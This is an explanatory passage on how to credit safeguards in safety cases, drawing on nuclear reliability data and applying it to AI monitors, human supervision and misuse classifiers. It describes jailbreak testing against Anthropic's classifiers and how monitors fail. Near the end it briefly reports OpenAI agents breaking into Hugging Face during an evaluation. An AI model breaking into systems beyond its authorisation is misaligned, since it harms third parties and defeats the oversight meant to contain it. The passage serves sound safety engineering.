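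The mean is the better figure to use in the risk calculation. Multiplying it by the number of demands gives the expected number of failures, which is what the remaining frequency is meant to be. Bishop and colleagues treat it as the number to use in a wider safety case, because it accounts for both the randomness of failures and the assessor's uncertainty about the failure rate.

Using the upper bound instead makes safeguards look worse than they probably are, and is most unfair to those with short records. For example, a filter that stopped all of 20 test requests has an upper bound of 14%, while one that missed 30 of 300 has an upper bound of about 13%. Ranking them by the bound would narrowly favor the second filter, even though it is known to miss a tenth of requests. The means under a uniform prior are 4.5% and 10%, which more sensibly favor the first. A similar problem arises in drug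 regulation, where companies must use 3/n for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

The drawback of the mean is that it depends on the prior. With a clean record, switching from the Jeffreys to the uniform prior doubles the expected number of failures, though neither prior reflects anything about the filter. The mean also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, since 3% may come from 29 tests or 29,000.

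When two safeguards are combined, their separate 95% confidence bounds may both hold with only 90% confidence. Multiplying their mean failure rates also understates the chance that both fail if they share an unknown failure rate. Suppose a filter design has passed 20 tests, and assume, generously, that two copies of it fail independently at the design's true failure rate. Squaring the uniform-prior mean of 4.5% gives a 0.21% chance that both miss a request. The correct figure is 0.40%, because if the design is worse than expected, both copies are worse.

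With few or no failures and no documented evidence for a prior, the safety case should credit the safeguard at the bound, because the mean would mostly reflect a conventional choice of prior. If comparable safeguards supply a defensible prior, or the tests have produced about ten failures, the mean is the better figure to use. Either way, the developer should report both numbers and the raw counts so that a reviewer can try another prior. The bound already accounts for a small number of tests, so a developer who uses it should not subtract a further margin for that reason. It does not account for unrepresentative tests or lenient graders, which need a separate discount.

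## What can stand in for a missing track record?

A new safeguard has had few failures and often few demands, so its developer has to estimate its failure rate from data on similar equipment, expert opinion, near misses, deliberate tests or a forecast based on those tests. Any of these estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten with no obvious sign of error.

### Generic data

An engineer who needs a failure rate for a new pressure sensor usually looks it up in a handbook. The offshore industry has pooled its reliability records in one since 1981, as Wen (2023) notes in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*. Compilers collect reports from many sites, decide which events count as failures, and divide the failure count by the number of demands or hours in use. A site can then use the resulting rate as a prior and update it with its own record.

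The table is misleading if the site's equipment differs from the equipment in the table. US nuclear plants ran into this problem after the Fukushima accident of 2011, in which a tsunami cut off the plant's power and cooling. In 2012 the NRC ordered them to prepare for a similar loss. The US plants bought portable generators, pumps and compressors for crews to move into place and connect in an emergency. The industry calls this programme FLEX.

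Plant owners then wanted credit for the equipment in their risk models. Their trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, issued guidance for this in 2016 (NEI 16-06). Under it, owners can make a qualitative argument, use a simplified numerical estimate, or fully include the equipment in the plant's risk model. Full inclusion needs failure rates, and there were none. *Joint BWROG/PWROG Technical Committee Meetings* (Franovich, Weerakkody and colleagues, 2018) named two obstacles to credit: the lack of operating data, and methods for estimating human error that did not suit all the tasks involved.

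One way around the first obstacle was to use the failure rates of a plant's permanent equipment for its portable equipment. The owner of Nine Mile Point 1, a reactor in New York State, did this and doubled the rates to allow for the difference. NRC's *Staff Observations on Response to Questions 06 & 22 (FLEX credit)* (2023) objected that the factor of two "seems arbitrary". By then the industry had collected data in which portable equipment failed to start 10 to 16 times as often as permanent equipment, so doubling understated these failures by a factor of five to eight. The NRC's updated assessment of the guidance, in May 2022, had already told plants not to use permanent-equipment rates.

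The choice of rate mattered because the owner was using the risk model to calculate how long the reactor could keep running with safety equipment out of service. In two cases, uncertainty about the portable equipment changed the permitted time by 50% or more.

### What the collected data showed

The data came from 99 plants. Degonish (2022), in *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis*, compiled them for an association of reactor owners.

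| Portable equipment | Attempts to start | Failures to start | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 1,549 | 67 | 4.4% |
| Combustion turbine generators | 226 | 7 | 3.3% |
| Diesel pumps | 2,236 | 75 | 3.4% |
| Motor-driven pumps | 475 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Air compressors | 263 | 6 | 2.5% |

A generator also has to keep running. The diesel generators failed at a rate of about 1% per hour of running. At that rate, a generator that a plant needs for 24 hours would either fail to start or stop too soon about one time in four, which gives a risk reduction factor of only 4. But the average test run lasted little more than half an hour, so the data cannot show whether the hourly rate holds for a whole day. Nine Mile Point's owner argued that failures cluster in the first hour, which would make the 24-hour figure too pessimistic. NRC staff replied that the earliest failures,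 before a generator reached stable running, already counted as failures to start.

These rates depend heavily on how the analysts counted. The plants reported 794 events, and the analysts counted 192 of them as failures. Degonish also had to estimate many of the attempts from maintenance schedules, because plants had not logged them. NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) found that an earlier draft had no explicit definition of failure and might have counted a single start twice, once for a monthly test and once for an annual one. Some generators had passed only because someone had a battery charging cable on hand, and a cable might not be available in an emergency.

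According to *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis* (Montecalvo, 2020), that draft put the diesel generators' start-failure rate at three times the rate for permanent ones. The later comparison of 10 to 16 times covers more types of equipment, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, a developer who relied on the draft would have claimed far too much.

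The draft had also split the equipment into 16 categories, some with very little data. For 11 of its 32 failure rates, it started from figures for permanent equipment and adjusted them by engineering judgement. The NRC's auditors distrusted this, and Degonish replaced the 16 categories with the five in the table. The new categories need less judgement, but they combine equipment with different failure rates. High-pressure diesel pumps failed to start in 11 of 134 attempts, or 8.2%, while one class of lower-pressure pumps failed in 20 of 1,012, or 2.0%. A plant that uses the pooled 3.4% for a high-pressure pump assumes less than half the failure rate recorded for that class.

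Pooling can also make a table hard to correct. As a prior, the generators' start-failure rate has the weight of 1,550 demands. If one plant's generators fail 4 times in 20 attempts, a rate of 20%, the update raises their estimated rate only from 4.4% to 4.6%. The pooled figure is a precise estimate of the industry's average, but not necessarily of any one plant's rate.

Empirical Bayes instead estimates how widely failure rates vary between plants and uses that spread as the prior. Degonish used it for generators that stop while running, where plants seemed to differ. The resulting prior counts as much as 83 hours of running, compared with 937 for the pooled prior. A plant with two such failures in 20 hours would get an updated rate of 2.8% per hour, instead of 1.2% with the pooled prior.

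But empirical Bayes can give implausible results when data are sparse. For diesel pumps, it gave an average failure rate of 4.0% per hour but an implausibly low lower end of the range, so Degonish went back to pooling, which gave 1.6%. The change of method cut the estimated failure rate by more than half.

A developer that borrows another company's published miss rate to estimate that of its own chatbot filter would face the same problems with less data. It would need at least the raw counts, the definition of a miss and some reason to think that the two filters face similar attackers. The nuclear data also lack estimates of common-cause failure and time out of service, so they supply only part of a derating calculation.

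### Crews who rarely do the task

A portable generator provides protection only after someone fetches, connects and starts it. The NRC found that errors in such work were hard to estimate with existing methods because the work takes place outside the control room. In comments on industry proposals, NRC staff also objected that the industry treated available time as the main influence on reliability. They thought that task complexity, the frequency of training and experience of the situation arguably mattered more.

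Suppose a crew fails to connect the generator one time in ten. Together with the 4.4% chance that the generator does not start, this leaves the plant without power 14% of the time. Even if the generator always started, that figure would only fall to 10%. Wen lists one in ten as the typical failure rate for an operator responding to an alarm. But an operator at a familiar console has an easier job than a crew hauling a generator across a flooded site, so using Wen's figure for the crew would repeat the mistake that Nine Mile Point made with machines.

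In April 2018, the NRC held a formal session to collect experts' estimates, and Xing (2019), in *Utilization of Expert Judgment to Support Human Reliability Analysis*, recommended releasing the resulting papers as useful for licensing reviews. After visiting plants, the NRC later applied a newer method, designed for work outside the control room, to portable equipment. In this family of methods, analysts identify the conditions that make errors more likely, such as cold, poor visibility or an unfamiliar task, and look up error rates for them. Analysts must therefore state why they expect a crew to fail, but the rates still come largely from other people doing other tasks.

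### Scoring the experts

Experts asked to estimate a failure rate often disagree by a factor of ten or more, and a simple average gives overconfident experts as much weight as the rest. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights experts by their performance on questions whose answers the analyst already knows.

Each expert answers perhaps ten of these calibration questions as well as the real ones, giving a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert's answers would differ at least this much from the expected pattern by chance. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is too low.

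Suppose the true value falls outside Anna's range on one of ten questions and outside Ben's on six. If the other true values fall evenly above and below their middle estimates, Anna's calibration score is about 0.68 and Ben's is about 0.002. Even if Ben's narrower ranges give him twice Anna's information score, she gets nearly 200 times his weight. If she expects a filter to miss 10% of dangerous requests and he expects 1%, the weighted estimate is just under 10%, while a simple average would be 5.5%.

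Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). When they set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the results on the rest, weighting scored higher than simple averaging in 26 studies. The score was calibration multiplied by information, and the gain came from information. The weighted estimates were much narrower but somewhat less well calibrated. This is a mixed result for a safety case, where a range that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide.

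The method also depends on whether skill at the calibration questions carries over to the questions the safety case needs answered. An expert who can predict how often hired testers will beat a filter may be unable to predict how often a determined criminal will. Analysts cannot write calibration questions about events that have never happened, because the answers are unknown. If every expert shares a mistaken assumption, weighting their estimates differently will not correct it.

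### Near misses

Some information about rare accidents comes from commoner events that could have led to one. If a chatbot's first filter misses a dangerous request and a second filter stops it, no harm follows, but the developer has learned something about both filters. The estimate is a product:

accident frequency = near-miss frequency × chance that the remaining safeguards fail

The NRC applies this to reactors by tracking precursors, which are events where the chance of damage to the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong, was at least about one in a million. It identified 93 precursors from 2013 to 2022, when no US reactor core was damaged. With roughly 95 reactors in operation, that is about one precursor per ten reactor-years. These precursors show which safeguards fail and how often, while the accident record alone would give only an upper bound on the rate of core damage.

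The second factor is the weaker one because it usually comes from a model or from tests done under other conditions. Suppose 40 dangerous requests a year get past the first of the two correlated filters described earlier. A developer who uses the second filter's overall miss rate of 10% would expect four harmful answers, but the filter misses 37% of the requests that get past the first, which gives about 15.

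A count of near misses also depends on how the developer finds them. A developer that improves its logging will find more even if the system has become safer, and one that punishes staff for reporting near misses will find fewer. The trend is weak evidence about safety unless the method of detection has stayed the same.

### Deliberate tests

Tests create demands on a safeguard that would otherwise take years to occur. All 4,749 attempts to start portable equipment in Degonish's tables came from tests and maintenance, because no plant had needed the equipment in an emergency. Similarly, a developer can send attacks to its own filter, and a plant can stage a drill to see whether operators respond to an AI monitor's warning.

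But a test reveals only the faults it can trigger. Most of the generators were tested without load, and NRC auditors pointed out that some faults, such as those in the cooling system, may show only under load. Degonish answered that at most one recorded failure looked like a failure to take load, and concluded that such failures were unimportant. This is weak evidence, because generators that seldom carry a load have few chances to fail under one.

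Plant engineers have a formula for this. Suppose faults arise at a rate λ, and a partial test finds a share E of them. Partial tests take place at intervals of T, and a full test, which finds everything, at intervals of τ. A fault that arises at a random moment stays hidden for half a test interval on average. The general equations in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* then reduce, for a single device with rare faults, to:

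probability of failure on demand ≈ E × λT/2 + (1 − E) × λτ/2

For example, an emergency shutdown device might develop a hidden fault once every ten years on average. A monthly test finds 60% of faults and an annual overhaul finds the rest. Faults that the monthly test finds disable the device for an average of 0.6 × 0.1 × (1/12)/2 = 0.25% of the time, and the rest disable it for 0.4 × 0.1 × 1/2 = 2%, for a total of 2.25%.

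| Monthly test finds | Full test | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | Every year | 5% | 20 |
| 60% of faults | Every year | 2.25% | 44 |
| All faults | Not needed | 0.42% | 240 |
| 60% of faults | Every five years | 10% | 10 |

An owner who wrongly assumes that the monthly test finds every fault would claim a risk reduction factor of 240 instead of 44. Testing daily would lower the failure probability only from 2.25% to 2.01%, because the test misses 40% of faults, and these are found only at the overhaul.

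The share E can be estimated from records if someone carries out full tests. The paper's example has six oxygen sensors at each of four sites, which owners test partially every three months and fully once a year. Over four years, partial tests found 16 failures and full tests found 35, so partial tests found 31% of the total. Because the partial tests covered only the first nine months of each year, the paper multiplies this share by 12/9 and estimates E at 42%. Moving the three partial tests to months 4.8, 7.8 and 10.1 would cut the system's failure probability by about 10% at no extra cost.

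A chatbot filter has no full test, because nobody can list every attack. A developer can treat its standard set of attacks as the partial test and occasional attempts by skilled outsiders as something closer to a full test. If the outsiders mostly find weaknesses that the standard set could not reveal, E is low, and more runs of the standard set will justify little additional credit.

### Forecasting from the tail

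A model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still misbehave when millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such misbehavior from tests in which nothing went wrong. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it refuses once might still get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Measuring this chance, which the paper calls the prompt's elicitation probability, gives much more information than a single refusal does.

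The forecast uses only the riskiest prompts. As the number of prompts grows, the highest elicitation probability among them rises, and its logarithm tends to shrink towards zero by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in prompts. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it to the scale of actual use. In the invented example below, testers measure the first two rows, and the logarithm in each later row is two thirds of the one before it.

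| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest prompt gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

Small risks can also add up over many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%.

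To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 prompts would be. They mostly measured risk as the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

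The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the prompts rather than only the riskiest. In a smaller and more realistic test, which sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

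These results support using the method more as a warning than as a source of credit. The fit rests on ten data points, and the experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while popular models receive billions of prompts. Most importantly, the forecast, like the confidence bound, requires test prompts that resemble those in use, and Jones and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to the model's refusals. The models they tested also had no separate filters. To forecast for a filter, a developer would need a graded score from it, such as its estimate of how dangerous a request is, because a yes or no gives nothing to extrapolate.

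### Which substitute to use first

Deliberate tests of the safeguard itself should come first, because they are the only substitute that can quickly produce many demands on it and because outsiders can repeat them. Near misses should come next because, although they are fewer and harder to interpret, they arise from real demands and so can reveal that the tests are too easy.

Generic data rank third, as a prior for a safeguard whose own record is still short. They should get more weight when the equipment, its maintenance and its use closely match the new setting, and little when someone has to adjust for the difference using a round number like two. Tail forecasts help show whether a test was large enough, but their errors can exceed a factor of ten, so they are better grounds for reducing credit than for granting it.

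Expert judgement comes last because it can be made without observing the safeguard. It is hard to avoid entirely, because often nothing else can estimate the share of faults that tests cannot reveal. A safety case should show each expert estimate separately, with the experts' range and calibration scores, so that a reviewer can see how much credit would remain if the experts were wrong by a factor of ten.

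## What counts as availability for an AI safeguard?

An AI safeguard is available if it is running, in the version and with the settings that its developer tested, when a demand arrives. To earn credit, it must also receive the input in question, recognise the problem and bring about a response before the harm occurs. The derating formula counted recognition and response together as effectiveness. For AI it helps to separate them, because retraining a model may improve its detection but does nothing for an operator who responds too slowly:

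D = availability × coverage × detection × timely response

As in the fire and gas calculation, each factor is measured only on the demands that passed the previous one. Suppose an AI system watches a plant's cameras for leaks. Of 1,000 leaks, 950 happen while it is running, and 760 of those are in view of a camera. The system recognises 684 of the 760, and operators stop 650 of them before they cause harm. The four factors are 95%, 80%, 90% and 95%, so D is 0.65 and the risk reduction factor is 2.9. A developer who used only the 90% from detection tests would claim a risk reduction factor of 10.

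A wrong denominator can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. The system recognised 72% of the leaks that happened while it was running (684 of 950), and the misses already include leaks that no camera could see. Multiplying the 72% by the 80% coverage would count those leaks twice and lower D to 0.52.

| Factor | Which demands count | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | All demands | Outages, model version, alarm threshold, results of regular test inputs |
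| Coverage | Those that arrive while the safeguard is running | Which camera or channel each input came through, and whether the safeguard received it |
| Detection | Those the safeguard received | Its decision, and the right answer from a later check |
| Timely response | Those it detected | When the problem began, when the alert went out, when the response was complete, and the deadline |

The safeguard's own log cannot give the number of demands, because it has no entry for leaks the system did not detect. That number has to come from maintenance records, a second sensor, an audit of a random sample, or test inputs that staff insert.

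The log should record the model version because test results apply only to the version tested. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, warns that changing the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the change. Time spent running an untested version should therefore count as downtime, even if the server never stopped.

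### Weld inspection

ONR has examined two uses of AI in nuclear plants with the companies that want to adopt them. They used a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies draft parts of a mock safety case together before anyone relies on the system. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, although it is not a formal regulatory position.

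The first use is inspecting welds, where a missed defect could let radioactive material leak. A radiographer now examines images of each weld for flaws such as pores. Under the proposal, one AI component would sort the images into cleared and defective, and a second would sort the defects into acceptable and actionable. The radiographer would review every image with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of actionable defects, shown with 95% confidence.

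A demand here is a weld with an actionable defect. As calculated earlier, testing on 29 such welds with no misses would meet the target. These welds are scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so ONR suggests considering whether images from other applications or synthetic images would be appropriate. Either kind of test image might not resemble the real ones.

The target has to apply to the two components together. If the first flags 90% of actionable defects and the second correctly labels 90% of those, the system detects only 81%, which lowers the risk reduction factor from 10 to 5.3. The developers also train and test the models only on images of defects, so their tests can measure misses but not how many sound welds the system would send to the radiographer.

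Reviewing a sample of the images the AI cleared adds almost no protection. If 100 of 10,000 welds have actionable defects and the AI misses ten, a random 5% sample of the cleared images will include, on average, 0.5 of those ten. The sample is also a weak measure of detection. Each missed defect has a 95% chance of being left out, so even if the AI missed 58, there is about a 5% chance that the sample would contain none of them (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05). If the AI found 90 defects and the sample contained no misses, the true detection rate could still be as low as 90 out of 148, or 61%. Mixing images with known defects into the normal workflow would check detection with less work, provided they are as hard to read as real ones.

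A safety case could give the same AI more credit in a different role. Adelard describes an arrangement in which a human still does the whole task and the AI works alongside, raising an alert when the two disagree. If the radiographer and the AI each miss 10% of defects and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the pair reaches the risk reduction factor of 27 calculated earlier for two such safeguards. This arrangement loses most of the labour saving, and so probably part of the proposed system's overall benefit, which ONR roughly estimates at £20 million for a typical new-build project. Adelard also warns that people who rely on the AI to catch their mistakes may lose skill.

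Availability hardly matters in either arrangement. If the system is down, images can wait or go to a radiographer, as long as nobody puts the weld into service in the meantime.

### Waste sorting

The second use is picking intermediate-level radioactive waste out of low-level waste. Staff now sort the waste by eye and check the items with a gamma detector, and ONR reports that this process makes no sorting errors. An AI component would replace the visual step to increase throughput. Its detection performance is currently about 80%, and the objective is to keep sorting errors at zero.

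The gamma detector, the second layer, contains no AI but still depends on the AI's output. In ONR's description, the detector verifies the radioactivity of the items that the AI has identified, so it can correct false alarms but never examines an item that the AI overlooked. The table assumes that the AI finds 80 of 100 intermediate-level items, that the gamma detector recognises 95% of those it examines, and that the two fail independently.

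| Arrangement | Items correctly separated | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 5 |
| Gamma detector examines only the items the AI picked | 76 | 4.2 |
| Gamma detector examines every item | 99 | 100 |

In the second arrangement, the detector slightly reduces protection, because four items the AI had correctly picked go back into the low-level waste. The detector may still be worth having, since false alarms fill expensive storage. But the operators cannot meet the zero-error objective unless something examines the items the AI leaves behind.

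Another proposal in the same project uses video of falling drops of radioactive sludge to estimate how runny it is, and the AI then advises an operator on how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. The demand is the decision about the container rather than the reading of a single drop. If two of the three readings are right, the middle value will be close enough for that decision. When each reading is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, 90% of sets of three will contain at least two right readings. That could fall much closer to 80% if poor lighting tends to spoil all three readings at once.

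### Strict controls first

ONR advises operators who are very uncertain about an AI component's reliability to begin with strict controls. As they learn from operation, they can reduce or remove controls that prove unnecessarily burdensome. The design must allow for this from the start. In waste sorting, for example, operators could measure how often the AI misses an item or raises a false alarm during early operation.

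This works well with derating if the early controls also count misses. If staff re-examine everything the AI has sorted, each intermediate-level item becomes a test with a known answer, and 299 such items without a miss would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 1%. Relaxing a control also weakens the measurement. If staff re-examine only one item in ten, they will take about ten times as long to notice that detection has worsened. Some re-examination should therefore continue even when it is no longer needed as direct protection.

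Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes a similar order for the whole industry. Plants would start with systems whose failures cannot affect safety functions, such as those that forecast maintenance needs, and then move to systems that conventional equipment can keep within safe limits.

### Monitors around an AI component

An AI component that does useful work in a plant may itself need safeguards. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in the component alone, so the safety case must rest mainly on the system around it. Adelard describes three kinds of automatic monitor.

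An environment monitor checks coverage, meaning whether the AI is working in the conditions it was designed for. Checking a temperature is simple, but checking that an image has suitable lighting is much harder. Adelard suggests changing the surroundings instead, for example by installing lamps and monitoring the light level. It advises against relying heavily on software that tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because that software also depends on the training data. A plant could also restrict the AI to inputs like those already tested, but would then lose much of the benefit of using AI. Inputs that the monitor rejects count as uncovered, and whatever handles them instead needs its own credit.

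A health monitor checks the AI for internal signs of trouble, such as low confidence or an answer that changes when the input changes slightly. It usually depends on the component it is checking, which is a weakness. If the training data contained no examples of a certain defect, the model may miss the defect and report high confidence that the weld is sound.

A behaviour monitor restricts what the AI can do, whatever its output. Examples include a boundary that a vehicle cannot cross and an interlock on a valve. A demand for this monitor is an AI output that would cause harm without intervention. Engineers can test an interlock without understanding the AI, so they can justify the credit they give it. However, it covers only hazards that take the system past the limit. An interlock that stops a valve from opening beyond 60% gives no protection if the AI sets the valve to 40% when the safe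 setting is 10%. A tighter limit covers more hazards but leaves the AI less room to be useful.

For some tasks, conventional software can check the AI's proposal before anyone acts on it. An AI that designs components can fail most of the time without causing harm if a reliable simulation rejects the bad designs. The credit then belongs to the simulation, and the AI's success rate affects only how long the work takes.

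### Why a confidence score is not a probability

Many models report a confidence score with each answer. Adelard says that this score is at best an approximation, and that nobody should treat it as a probability or base reliability calculations on it. Some models learn to produce the score during training, as they learn to produce their answers. Others derive it from the strength of the output signal or from how stable the answer is. None of these methods measures how often the answer is right, so if a model clears 1,000 welds with 99% confidence in each, we can't conclude that it made about ten mistakes.

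Developers can measure how often answers with a given confidence score are wrong. If testers check 1,000 welds that the model cleared with 99% confidence and find defects in 70, they have measured an error rate of 7% for answers with that score. That rate applies only to inputs like those in the test, and the score is least trustworthy for unfamiliar inputs, where a warning would be most useful.

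A confidence score can still be a good trigger. A plant could send every weld with a score below 95% to a radiographer, then measure what share of defective welds this arrangement catches. The safety case would base its credit on that share, so the scale of the score would not matter.

An explanation of the AI's reasoning cannot replace measured detection. Participants in an international project on AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data concluded that explainability alone is not enough where safety implications are high. Multiple layers of protection remain the foundation, according to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*.

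### The limits of human supervisors

A person can supervise an AI by approving each action in advance or by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Advance approval removes most of the time pressure if the process can safely wait, so its success depends mainly on whether the person recognises a bad proposal. A person who steps in must also act before the harm occurs. Adelard gives the example of a safety driver in an autonomous vehicle, who must notice unsafe driving and take over in time to prevent a collision.

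A supervisor has no way to notice some errors. Adelard's route map separates failures that monitors or people would easily spot from plausible but wrong ones, which may go unnoticed until other equipment is affected. If supervisors have no way to notice 30% of an AI's dangerous errors, human supervision can stop at most 70% of the dangerous errors, so its risk reduction factor cannot exceed 3.3.

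The route map leaves failure frequency out of its risk table because it may be hard to determine, particularly for inputs unlike the training data. Derating needs that figure, so this is a serious objection to it. A developer can measure how often supervisors catch errors planted in a test, but for kinds of error that nobody knows how to plant, the safety case should assume that supervisors catch none.

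False alarms can also make operators less likely to respond to real detections. Suppose 10 of 10,000 items are dangerous, and an AI flags nine of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. The operator receives about 109 alerts, of which about 8% are real. Adelard notes that operators may come to ignore a sensor like this. If a lower alarm threshold raises detection from 90% to 98% but the extra false alarms cut timely response from 90% to 75%, the product of the two falls from 0.81 to 0.74, even though a test of the model alone would show an improvement.

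Operators can also trust an AI too much. According to Adelard, they may assume it is equally good on all inputs, or trust it on hard cases because it did well on easy ones. A drill should therefore include cases where the AI is wrong or silent, as well as cases where it raises a correct alarm.

The factor for timely response has to be calculated from the whole spread of response times, since an average can hide late ones. Suppose a tank overflows ten minutes after a valve sticks and the AI needs one minute to notice, which leaves the operator nine minutes. If 20 of 100 drill responses take longer than nine minutes, the factor is 80%, even if the average response takes only five.

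### Classifiers against misuse

Some of the most detailed published results for safeguards around general-purpose models concern Anthropic's misuse classifiers, models that screen users' requests and the chatbot's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation. Anthropic listed allowed and forbidden kinds of content, allowing a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. It used its model Claude to generate many examples of both kinds and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

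Anthropic then tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to get forbidden answers. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model's own training would have let through, a risk reduction factor of 19.5. The factor for the model and classifiers together is 22.7, because the model alone refused 14% of the attacks. A safety case that credits the model's refusals separately has to use 19.5 for the classifiers to avoid counting those refusals twice.

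These figures measure detection on attacks that Anthropic chose, with the classifiers running and every request passing through them. They do not measure availability or coverage in service.

In human testing, a safeguard's measured failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The demonstration drew 13,960 users, of whom 339 passed at least one question and four passed all eight. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on all the questions.

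| What counts as a failure | Users who achieved it | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to at least one question | 339 | 2.4% |
| Answers to all eight questions | 4 | 0.03% |
| A universal jailbreak | 1 | 0.007% |

A safety case needs to use the definition that matches the harm. If one answer would be enough to cause the harm, the relevant figure is about 340 times the one for universal jailbreaks. None of the three figures is a failure rate for real attackers, since most visitors were probably not skilled or persistent. Anthropic also points out that an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded, and that the classifiers stayed unchanged all week, whereas in deployment Anthropic could respond to new attacks.

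The second generation works in two stages. A probe, a test of the model's internal activity that takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. That classifier reads the question and answer together and makes the final judgement jointly with a probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the results.

| | First generation | Second generation |
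|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Human testing | About 3,700 hours in the public demonstration | About 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks found in that testing | 1 | 0 |

The first stage only passes exchanges on to the second, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. But as in the weld inspection, the system can't catch more than the first stage flags. If the probe flags 98% of dangerous exchanges and the second stage blocks 97% of those, the system stops 95%. To measure how much the first stage misses, the developer has to check a sample of the traffic it let through.

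The lack of universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If testers found them at the earlier rate of one in 3,700 hours, they would still have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Anthropic has stronger evidence from human testing, where it reports that reading questions and answers together cut successful attacks by more than half. Outsiders also helped test the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) thanks British and American government institutes, among others, for attacking versions of it.

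Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic expresses as 0.005 per thousand queries. A safety case cannot use this discovery rate as the probability of failure on demand, because someone who has found a vulnerability can reuse it until the developer closes it. For that person, the filter is in effect down during that time. If attackers find a new vulnerability on average 100 days after the last one is closed, and the developer takes ten days to close each one, the filter is down for them 9% of the time. The risk reduction factor against those attackers then cannot exceed 11, however few vulnerabilities there are per thousand queries. The log should therefore record how long each vulnerability stayed open.

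Anthropic's recent practice resembles ONR's advice to start strictly. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against cyber misuse while it worked on its classifiers, and accepted that they would block some harmless uses. It had earlier relaxed the biology safeguards on Fable 5, which switch users to a less capable model when a query looks risky. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut these switches by about 85% in testing. To keep the same credit after such a change, a developer has to show that detection of dangerous requests has not fallen along with the false alarms.

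### Coverage across channels

Before the November 2026 US elections, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of their October answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated. For Anthropic's Claude, it was one in three. In one case, the registration deadlines Claude gave for a Michigan district were later than the real ones.

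Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the study through its developer interface, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. This would be a gap in coverage. A safeguard that corrects 80% of wrong answers on the website corrects 48% overall if 40% of questions arrive through a channel without it.

The nonprofit said it had compared the two channels and found similar results. If so, either the safeguards were active on both or they made little difference to these errors. In both cases, the high error rate would be a problem of detection or response. Only a large comparison can settle this, because with 100 questions per channel and an error rate of one in three on both, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points. Anthropic could answer this question more directly from a log of which safeguards were active for each request.

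Developers' internal work is another channel where safeguards may be unavailable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That testing is evidence about detection, but if the safeguards were not in force during the evaluation, a safety case that includes internal testing has to count such runs as uncovered and give the safeguards no credit for them.

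OpenAI has since added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. Stopping an agent matters because agents can do harm within minutes. A monitor that reviews records the next day might recognise the same problems without preventing any of that harm. An agent's log should therefore include how many actions the agent took between its first unauthorised action and the stop.

### Detection when the failure is covert

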